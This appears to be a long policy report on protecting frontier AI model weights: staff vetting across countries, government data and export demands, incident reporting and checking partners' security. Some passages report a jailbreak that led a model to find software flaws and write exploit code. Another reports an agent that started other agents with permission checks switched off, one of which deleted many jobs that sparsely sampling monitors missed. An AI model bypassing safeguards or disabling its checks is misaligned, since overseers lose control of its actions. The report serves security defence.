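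The best evidence on the other side comes from a study of real behaviour. Fisman and Miguel (2007) counted unpaid parking tickets among UN diplomats in New York, who were immune from fines. Diplomats from countries that rank as more corrupt left more tickets unpaid, which suggests that habits from home matter when nobody enforces the rule. In late 2002 the city began taking away the diplomatic number plates of persistent offenders, and unpaid violations fell by about 98 per cent. Espionage is very different from illegal parking, but it is encouraging for a developer that enforcement had a far larger effect than origin.

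Improving workload and management looks more useful for everyday compliance. Posey and Shoss (2022) had more than 330 remote workers keep diaries for two weeks. Two-thirds broke a security rule at least once, and people broke rules more often on stressful days. Of the deliberate breaches, 85 per cent were attempts to get work done or help a colleague, and only 3 per cent were malicious. D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014) surveyed 539 employees and found that those who felt their security duties were excessive or confusing were more likely to excuse breaking the rules.

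Both studies relied on people's own reports, and a spy is unlikely to admit to spying in a research diary. The studies explain why an overworked engineer might copy weights to a less protected server, but they are little help in understanding an engineer who sells weights.

Research on malicious insiders starts from known offenders. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme examined 49 cases of computer sabotage and found that 92 per cent followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. The figure has no comparison group, and many people have disputes at work without sabotaging anything, so the finding supports fair treatment and prompt removal of access more than suspicion of unhappy staff. It is also not direct evidence about theft by people like Li, who had apparently just become rich.

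No study appears to have measured whether nationality predicts theft of AI secrets, and such theft is so rare that even a real difference would be nearly useless for screening. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 would sell weights, and three in 10,000 among people from one country. Refusing to hire from that country would turn away 9,997 honest people for every three thieves. Such a ban would have missed Abouammo, a US citizen, and North Koreans who pose as Americans would easily get past it. It would also usually be illegal, and it could discourage remaining staff from reporting an approach by a foreign government, for fear of attracting suspicion.

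A foreign government may threaten relatives who live in its territory, and an employer can reasonably offer confidential help to anyone this happens to. Developers can ask all staff, whatever their nationality, to report such pressure and any outside job. Ding did not tell Google about either of his Chinese companies. Such a rule would have given Google clear grounds to act sooner if it had learned of either one.

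### Recruiting from the CIA

Developers have begun hiring people with counterintelligence experience. According to a November 2026 Financial Times report cited by Constantin, OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. The newspaper relied partly on people familiar with the companies' plans. Some appointments are public. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director of the CIA.

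The companies are also restricting physical access. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" that separate secret projects from the rest of the office. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

In October 2026 prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). The charge is unproven. Such a recorder could pick up a training method from a conversation but could not take the weights. RAND recommends routine sweeps for hidden devices at SL3, which directly address this risk.

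Separate rooms and device sweeps can work in any office that has the space. Former American intelligence officers are harder to use abroad. They know whom to call at the FBI in San Francisco, but in Bengaluru or Munich they would need local contacts, and staff might not welcome a former CIA officer reading their logs. A developer could put someone local in charge of each investigation while using the same rules in every office for when to open one.

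Anthropic says it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Outsiders can't tell from this whether a contractor abroad gets the same treatment as an employee at headquarters. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators how they vet staff, how many security violations they record and how many people have each level of access. This information would be confidential, because publishing it could help a malicious insider. If developers broke it down by office and separated employees from contractors, regulators would see fairly quickly where a developer's programme is weaker.

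### One job in three cities

A developer might want to fill the same engineering post in San Francisco, Munich and Bengaluru. Each engineer would repair the software that loads a model onto chips, and would occasionally have to read the weights to find a fault.

| Check | San Francisco | Munich | Bengaluru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents, seen in person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past jobs and degrees | Yes | Yes, with the candidate's knowledge | Yes |
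| Criminal record | Agency report, after a conditional offer | The candidate shows a certificate, if the employer can justify asking | Police or court search, though records are patchy |
| Credit history | Allowed for jobs with access to trade secrets (Labor Code § 1024.5) | Hard to justify for a technical job | Usually only if the candidate supplies it |
| Fresh outside screening every six months | Possible, with the required notices | Hard to justify without a new reason | Possible |
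| Recording every access to weights | Yes | Yes, after agreement with any works council | Yes |
| Constant keystroke recording | Possible, with notice | Generally unlawful | Possible, with notice |
| A second person approves each access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access that expires automatically | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In all three cities, the developer could verify identity and work history, run some form of criminal-record check, log access, require two-person approval and set access to expire. It could make these measures its baseline for the post. It would then have to decide what to do about credit reports, repeated screening and keystroke recording, which it could use in San Francisco but probably not in Munich.

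Those three would have done little in the cases above. Li, if xAI is right, had millions of dollars in cash, so a credit report would have made him look like a low risk. Someone bribed Abouammo after he was hired. KnowBe4's impostor had a clean report that belonged to someone else. Google already had enough records to catch Ding but didn't search them in time, so recording his every keystroke would mostly have added to the unsearched records.

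This comparison slightly understates the value of vetting, because people rejected after a background check never become public cases. Repeated screening might catch a few candidates placed by a foreign state, or someone who has recently fallen into debt. It seems worth having where it is lawful and staff accept it, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to protect weights.

The developer can make up for lighter screening in Munich by limiting how much the engineer there could steal. Using an approach from RAND's SL3, the engineer could work through reviewed software that shows only the part of the weights where the fault seems to be, and a colleague elsewhere could approve any wider access. If that works well in Munich, the developer has little reason to give anyone in San Francisco more access. The three posts would then have the same controls on weight access, though their screening paperwork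 would differ.

RAND's vetting rules are harder to satisfy, since the Munich engineer probably could not be screened every six months as RAND intends for SL3. A developer that claimed SL3 for that office would have to explain what it did instead, or give the Munich post no read access to the weights.

If a staffing firm supplies the Bengaluru engineer, the firm will usually do the vetting, and the developer will see only what the contract entitles it to see. Anthropic's admission about its labelling vendors shows how limited that screening can be. Before granting access to weights, the developer should check the engineer's identity itself and meet the engineer. Cloud companies' technicians remain subject to their employers' rules, and export law can separately restrict access to controlled technology by nationality.

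Contractors' pay also affects security. An engineer who earns much less than a colleague in San Francisco with the same access is cheaper to bribe and may have less to lose by leaving. No salary will match what a foreign state could offer for a frontier model's weights, but paying well and treating contractors fairly protects against smaller bribes and gives people a reason to report any they are offered.

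## What can a government demand of an office or data centre on its territory?

Governments can make three kinds of demands on a developer that affect the security of its weights. They can order it to hand over data or weaken its encryption. They can also restrict who may receive a technology. The United States' use of that power in June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models off the market for nearly three weeks. Finally, governments can require companies to keep systems in a certain place or report breaches by a deadline.

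### Orders to hand over data or weaken encryption

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a communications or cloud company subject to US jurisdiction must produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The act ended a dispute with Microsoft, which had argued that a US warrant did not cover emails it stored in Ireland. Prosecutors still need a warrant for the contents of stored files, so they must persuade a judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime.

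Weights on a rented server are customer files stored with a cloud company, so a US warrant served on Amazon could probably cover a copy in Frankfurt. No such warrant is publicly known, and few crimes seem likely to require weights as evidence. The US Justice Department describes the CLOUD Act as neutral on encryption, meaning that it creates no new power to make a company decrypt data. If only the developer has the key, the most Amazon can hand over is an encrypted file. Prosecutors could then go to the developer, and an American developer could not avoid their demands by storing its weights abroad.

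Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary issue a technical capability notice, which obliges a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to carry out warrants. The notice can require the operator to be able to remove encryption that it applied itself. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator must not reveal it without permission.

Apple received such a notice in January 2025, according to the *Washington Post*. It concerned iCloud backups protected by an optional setting that gives only the user the keys, and it reportedly applied to users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain that February and appealed to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence,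 announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' backups.

The obvious target of such a notice at an AI developer would be users' conversations, since weights aren't communications. But the same act also allows warrants to interfere with equipment. These warrants can cover other information on a computer, and telecommunications operators must help carry them out. The act defines operators so broadly that cloud companies almost certainly qualify and a developer offering a chatbot probably does. Whether anyone could use these powers to obtain weights is untested.

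The greater danger to weights may be indirect. If a notice led a cloud company to build a way around its encryption in London, the same bypass might expose a developer's weights stored there, and the cloud company could not warn the developer. Under a 2024 amendment, the Home Secretary can also require some operators to notify the government before changing their services in ways that would hinder surveillance. Turning on confidential computing might count as such a change.

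Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law does not list the data it covers. Some scholars stress its limits, pointing to the words "in accordance with the law" and the article requiring agencies to respect people's rights. Others think the wording hardly matters, because a company that refused would have no independent court to protect it. A developer should plan for the second view, since being wrong to trust the limits would harm it far more than being too cautious.

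As worded, the Chinese law could apply to model weights, although no public case shows anyone using it to obtain them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China and have no offices there, so a Chinese agency could demand little from them directly. They are exposed mainly through partners with staff in China, as in the case of the Microsoft engineers who helped maintain Pentagon systems. A Chinese agency can make demands of an engineer in Beijing who can log in to a server in Virginia, even though the server itself is out of its reach.

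### When sharing weights counts as exporting them

US export rules cover technology as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the release counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Sharing it with an engineer who was born in India and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore an export to Canada. US citizens and green-card holders aren't foreign persons under this rule. Employers who sponsor a worker for an H-1B visa already have to state on the form whether they need an export licence to share technology with that worker.

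Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law fits weights better than any other part of an AI system. A control on weights would hardly affect ordinary customers, who never see them, but it would affect the developer's own employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

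Since 2016, the export rules have not counted sending or storing properly encrypted technology abroad as an export, provided no third party gets the means to decrypt it and the company doesn't deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Knowingly giving a foreign person the key can count as an export. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup in Dublin without exporting anything, but the exemption would probably end when a server there decrypted the weights to run the model.

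These rules require a licence only when the government has decided to control the technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration published what became known as the diffusion rule. It limited exports of AI chips and added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to the control list. Open-weight models were exempt, and companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could use an exception if they met certain conditions. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

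The Trump administration announced two days before that deadline that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, but Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the category for weights as one the Commerce Department currently doesn't enforce. In practice, a developer needs no general licence for weights either way. The difference would matter if the government changed its mind, because it could start enforcing an existing category faster than it could write a new one.

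Two narrower powers still apply. A company needs a licence if it knows its technology is going to certain military or weapons uses. The Commerce Department can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never to restrict an AI model.

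### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to a source cited in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

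At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this included its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

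Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But a jailbreak prompted the order. Jailbreaks are a problem of model access, and none of the public accounts mentions a threat to the weights.

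David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak revealed only minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models Anthropic tested, some of them much weaker, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the test is specific enough for others to repeat. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

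On 26 June the government relaxed the order by letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, after the Commerce Department had looked at "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that, in over 99 per cent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found.

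Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, fast reports of serious jailbreaks and dedicated staff for joint research. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic told prospective investors that similar action could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

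Other developers may face similar but less dramatic demands. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners the government had approved.

### What it meant for Anthropic's foreign staff

For two weeks, a government order required Anthropic to have a licence to let its foreign employees use its two newest models. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher quoted by Arab News, said the order stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. NDTV reported that nearly a week after the order, many employees still had little idea why the government had issued it. Anthropic did not say in its two announcements how many employees the order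 affected.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Going by the letter's wording, they could use that version, which had fewer safeguards, four days before they could use the one with more.

The order affected offices abroad in two ways, because it restricted destinations as well as people. A British engineer in San Francisco needed a licence because of her nationality, and an American in the London office would apparently have needed one too, because London is outside the United States. As the rules on vetting showed, selecting staff by nationality is generally unlawful in Britain, and a US order doesn't change that. Cutting off the whole London office avoids this particular legal problem because it treats everyone there alike.

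A licence requirement also applies only to future transfers, so the order did not oblige Anthropic to return any copies of the weights that were already abroad to the US. Such copies may well have existed. Reddie's claim that frontier models' weights never leave US territory is doubtful for models that cloud companies serve from their own data centres in Europe and Asia.

Partners and customers had a harder task than Anthropic, which knew where its staff came from. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the models, including through other software that passed requests to them automatically. A labelling vendor with workers in ten countries would have had to make the same checks.

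A developer can prepare for another such order by recording which employees count as foreign persons, making sure it can withdraw access by person and by site within an hour, and staffing each critical job with enough people who would keep their access. Otherwise the order could weaken security, for instance by excluding the engineer who watches for intruders at night.

### Did the law allow the order?

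Commerce cited two provisions. One covers exports that could serve military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, which does not easily explain why the order also applied to Canadians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this second power. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether his department had followed the consultation process that the second power requires, and whether he planned to send equivalent letters to other developers.

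The weakest point is whether using a model counts as receiving it. Someone who sends a prompt gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review cites 2016 guidance from Commerce's export bureau that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can distil a model by asking it enough questions. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export of its source code, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct some of that code from the program.

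Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The export control rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify controlling those answers, but not banning all foreign use unless the safeguards could not reliably block them. Rozenshtein also points out that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the existing rules clearly covered it.

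A company sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted it a week later. An order limited to weights would have had a stronger legal basis. It would also have affected almost no customers while still restricting Anthropic's foreign engineers and its data centres abroad, so this version matters most for weight security.

### One breach, several deadlines

Incident-reporting rules apply to almost every developer with an international business. They differ in what counts as an incident, who must report it and how quickly.

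| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's cybersecurity directions of 2022 | Nearly all companies, including data centres | Noticing a listed incident, such as unauthorised access | 6 hours |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Cloud companies and data centre operators, among others | Learning of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a month after that for a final report |
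| GDPR | The company responsible for the personal data | Learning of a breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Learning of a safety incident | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

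Suppose an intruder steals the login of an engineer in Bengaluru, uses it to enter a rented data centre in Frankfurt, and copies a model's weights along with a list of European customers. The developer's security team notices at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

The Indian report is probably due at 3 p.m. that day, because the compromised account belongs to the Indian office. The cloud company must warn the German authorities by Tuesday morning if it learned of a significant incident at the same time. A data protection authority must be notified about the customer list by Thursday morning. The report to the EU's AI Office about the weights is due by Saturday. In California, where the developer has its headquarters, SB 53 would apparently require no report, because nobody has died or been injured.

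A developer that has to report an intrusion to an outside agency within six hours may not yet know what the intruder took or whether the intruder has left. Each further report puts details of the weakness on another organisation's computers. A short factual first report is therefore safer than a long one, and one central team should write all the reports so that they are consistent.

Reporting deadlines generally run from when a company learns of an incident, so a slow vendor doesn't necessarily make the developer miss one, but it does delay the developer's response. Mixpanel took 16 days to give OpenAI the data affected by its breach. A developer that wants one reporting rule everywhere could require every office and partner to tell its security team within an hour of noticing a problem, which would leave five hours to meet the shortest deadline in the table.

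Rules about where companies must keep data can affect where model weights are kept, even though they rarely mention weights. If a bank may process its customers' records only inside one country, any model it uses on those records has to run there, so the weights have to be there too. India's 2022 directions require companies to keep 180 days of system logs in the country, although officials later said copies could stay abroad if the company can produce them promptly. An intruder could learn from these logs how a developer has arranged its systems, even though they contain no weights.

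### Frontier models in the Gulf

All three kinds of pressure apply to a few very large data centres in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 agreed to build the first large part of the campus, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain plans several data centres, including a 500-megawatt one with xAI.

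The published security terms are short. The United Arab Emirates promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. American companies are to run much of the data centre capacity. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain. The approval was conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish. G42 had earlier removed Huawei equipment from its systems as part of the arrangements for a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft.

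These terms don't forbid keeping frontier weights in the Gulf, and now that the diffusion rule is gone, no general US rule does either. The Commerce Department may have set limits in the individual chip licences. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the Emirates to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. This suggests some frontier weights are already there, although Microsoft may send requests for certain models to another country.

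Sacks, who helped negotiate the deals, argued that smuggling was a small risk because the racks are about eight feet tall and weigh two tons, and an inspector can visit and count them. Supporters also argue that if the United States refuses to sell, Gulf states will buy from Huawei, and China will gain customers and influence.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained that nobody had made clear how the two governments would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a broader objection in a July 2025 memo to staff, which *Wired* published. He opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain military dominance or put pressure on democracies. In the same memo, he explained why Anthropic would still seek investment from the Gulf.

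Sacks and Schumer were mainly arguing about chips. An inspector who finds every rack in place can't tell from that whether someone has copied the weights. Promises to prevent diversion to China also don't cover the possibility that the host government wants the weights for itself.

That government would hardly need a law to compel access. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser, and Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain. RAND's warning about countries with forceful intelligence services applies here, and a Saudi official bribed Twitter's staff. Having an American operator inside the building helps, but the state controls the land and electricity it relies on.

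Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would create "data embassies", data centres on its soil subject to another country's law. This could remove a legal conflict over a Saudi court order. It would not protect against Saudi agents who ignored the arrangement, and a developer would find out only afterwards, if at all.

Confidential computing with the keys held in another country would protect the weights from an official with a court order or a stolen administrator's password, but much less well from a state that can seize a running machine. Guards can also lose control of a site during a war. In March 2026, drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The risk to the weights in such an attack comes from evacuation, which can leave the building unguarded.

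The case for running a model in the Gulf is therefore much stronger when the model is close in capability to the best open-weight models, since a thief would gain little. The published terms don't justify keeping an unreleased frontier model there.

### What changes if the keys or weights stay elsewhere?

A developer can keep weights out of a country, or store only encrypted copies there and hold the keys abroad. These measures work much better against some government demands than others.

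| Demand | Encrypted weights there, keys abroad | No weights or keys there |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over stored files | The government gets a file it can't read | There is nothing to hand over |
| Seize a machine while it runs the model | A skilled team may recover the weights | There is no such machine |
| Make local staff copy the weights | Fails only if they have no remote access and can't release a key | The same |
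| Weaken a cloud company's encryption | The developer's own encryption still protects stored weights | Weights are safe, but users' data may not be |
| Restrict staff by nationality | Remains | Remains |
| Report breaches | Remains | Remains if the developer has an office or customers there |
| Obey an order from the developer's home government | Remains | Remains |

The third row depends on how a developer sets up its offices. Moving the weights out of India achieves little if an engineer in Bengaluru can still open them remotely, because the police can force that engineer to do so. Requiring a second approval from someone in another country would help, as long as the same government cannot pressure anyone able to give that approval.

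Staff may still suffer for a refusal. Under India's Information Technology Act, officials can order a person in charge of a computer to help decrypt information, and anyone who doesn't assist can be imprisoned for up to seven years. An employee who has no way to release a key has a good defence, but may have to make it while in police custody. The developer should tell local staff and their lawyers in advance, in writing, what the staff can and can't access.

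Home governments are harder to avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so US courts and officials can order them to act wherever their weights are. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain and an American parent company, so both countries have jurisdiction over it. Keeping every copy in the United States would protect the weights from most foreign orders, but it would also put all of the developer's computing within reach of one government. In February 2026, that government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in June it restricted Anthropic's two newest ones.

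## How can anyone check that every site and partner meets the standard?

A developer that holds its keys abroad still depends on other companies' guards, staff and software, and must check that they are as good as promised. It can send a partner a questionnaire, ask for a certificate, inspect the premises, collect data from the machines or hire a team to try to break in. The later checks in this list reveal more but need more cooperation, and the cloud companies that hold copies of the weights are the partners most able to refuse.

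### Answers on a form

Most checks on vendors start with a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes one with 261 questions that a cloud company answers with yes, no or not applicable. The vendor has to commit to its answers in writing, which helps if one later turns out to be false. A vendor that struggles with basic questions is worth avoiding. But a questionnaire can't reveal a problem the person filling it in doesn't know about.

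Anthropic made this kind of mistake about itself in May 2025, when it listed "real-time classifier guards consistent across environments" among the measures that met its own criteria for third-party environments. From that month the classifiers were off for its labelling vendors' workers, a gap that Anthropic also missed in its February 2026 risk report. The entry's author was probably thinking of the cloud platforms that sell Claude, and the entry may have been accurate for them. But a customer who relied on it would have wrongly believed that the classifiers covered the vendors' 50,000 workers.

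A small vendor that wants a developer's business will usually answer the developer's questions, but more powerful organisations can leave them unanswered. For example, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered its written questions about the hacking incidents at Irregular, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

### What certificates cover

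An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether a company had suitable controls on a particular day. For a Type 2 report, it also assesses whether those controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The company describes its own system and chooses the controls, and the auditor tests samples of them.

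ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. A company assesses its risks, reviews a list of 93 possible controls and justifies any it leaves out. A certificate lasts three years, with lighter checks in between.

Both are reasonable evidence that a company has a working security programme and mostly follows it. Neither specifies what kind of attacker the company should be able to stop, so a payroll firm and a frontier developer can hold the same certificate, and neither certificate corresponds to one of RAND's Security Levels.

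Certificates are also limited in scope. A developer's SOC 2 report usually leaves out the cloud company's controls, which the cloud company's own report covers, so a reader needs both reports and has to check that each company does what the other's report assumes. For example, the developer's auditor might assume that the cloud company restricts who services the machines, while the cloud company's auditor assumes that the developer encrypts its files. If neither assumption is true, both companies can pass their audits while a technician has access to the unencrypted weights.

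Auditors don't necessarily visit every site either. Under the usual rule for a company with many similar sites, an ISO auditor visits roughly the square root of the number of sites. For 25 offices, that means five in the first audit and three in each of the next two years. If one office is weak and the auditor chooses at random, the first audit has a 20 per cent chance of including it. That is acceptable for judging a company's general management, but a thief could steal the weights through the one weak office.

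A vendor that refuses to get certified will lose customers, but it can more easily keep its full SOC 2 report private. Companies normally share these reports only under a confidentiality agreement, so the public sees a logo and can't tell what the auditor examined.

### The right to inspect

A contract can let the developer, or an auditor it chooses, visit a partner and examine its records. The developer can then choose which site to inspect and ask about the controls that protect the weights. But an announced inspection gives the partner time to prepare, and the inspector learns little about the partner's security during the rest of the year.

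Inspection rights weaken along a supply chain because the developer usually has no contract with a vendor's subcontractors, so it depends on the vendor to inspect them and enforce the standard. European data protection law requires something like a flow-down clause, under which a company that processes personal data for another must impose the same obligations on its subcontractors and remains liable if they fail. If nine in ten suppliers at each step properly passed on and enforced a requirement, it would reach only about 73 per cent of the companies three steps away.

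The big cloud companies generally give ordinary customers their auditors' reports instead of a right to inspect their sites. They argue, reasonably, that letting thousands of customers send inspectors into a data centre would be a security problem. But since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for critical computing services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. Several dozen European financial companies share the work by sending joint audit teams to the large cloud providers. In November 2025, EU regulators also put the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a list of 19 suppliers that they oversee directly.

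The cloud companies can therefore accommodate outside inspectors when the law requires it. Frontier developers have no such law to rely on, but they rent from the same few companies and could set up similar joint teams. One team could check the guards, entry logs and maintenance procedures for all the developers without seeing any of their weights.

### Evidence from the machines

A developer can collect technical evidence every minute, including login records, network traffic and the settings of its cloud accounts, and automatically compare it with what it should be. Remote attestation can also enforce the standard, because the developer can make it a condition of decrypting the weights. If a cloud company's machine doesn't produce a valid report, the developer's key service withholds the key, whereas a company that refuses an inspection can still run the model.

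But a valid report doesn't show who guards the room, whether the technician has passed a background check, or whether another copy of the weights is on a machine that never had to request the key.

Logs and monitors can only show the activity they cover. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitors read some kinds of internal AI activity in full, but sampled only 0.2 per cent of the traffic that included the hacking incidents behind the company's higher risk rating in August. In another incident, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged set an agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out by noticing that the jobs were missing, not from an alert. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

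This happened on systems that Anthropic controls. At a partner's site, a missing log is even easier to overlook, because the developer may not know that it should exist. A dashboard without warnings could mean that every site is secure or that one has stopped reporting. A developer needs a list of every system that should be sending data and an alarm for any that stops.

### Trying to break in

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October red-teamers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in third-party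 software. Both developers advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification, which weren't false, but nobody could have predicted either break-in from them.

A test team that breaks into a site proves that a way in exists, whatever the site's paperwork says. If the team fails, that is much weaker evidence that the site is secure, and its strength depends on the team's resources. Three people working for two weeks have far less time and money than the crime syndicates that SL3 is meant to stop, so their failure would be weak evidence that a site meets that level.

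It is also useful to have testers with inside knowledge and access. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. An outsider without access could hardly have found them.

Testing is hardest where two companies' responsibilities meet. Cloud companies let customers attack the servers they rent, within limits, but not the shared systems underneath or the building. A tester who ignores those limits may be committing a crime. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test courthouse security, including by entering at night. Police arrested two of the firm's testers inside a courthouse owned by the county, and the county sheriff did not accept that the state could authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors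 eventually dropped the charges. A developer that sends testers into a rented data centre without the owner's written permission exposes them to the same risk of arrest.

The EU act requires major financial companies to undergo realistic test attacks at least every three years, and these tests can include their technology suppliers. A frontier developer could negotiate similar tests in which the testers try to steal a decoy, a file of random numbers as large as the real weights and stored in the same way. The tests would not have to expose the cloud company's other customers or put the real model at risk.

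### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level Rosen considers well below what it takes to stop a state such as China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) adds that Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten supply-chain controls and give fewer employees access, which could slow their work. Rosen also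 wants the government to share specialised expertise and classified threat assessments.

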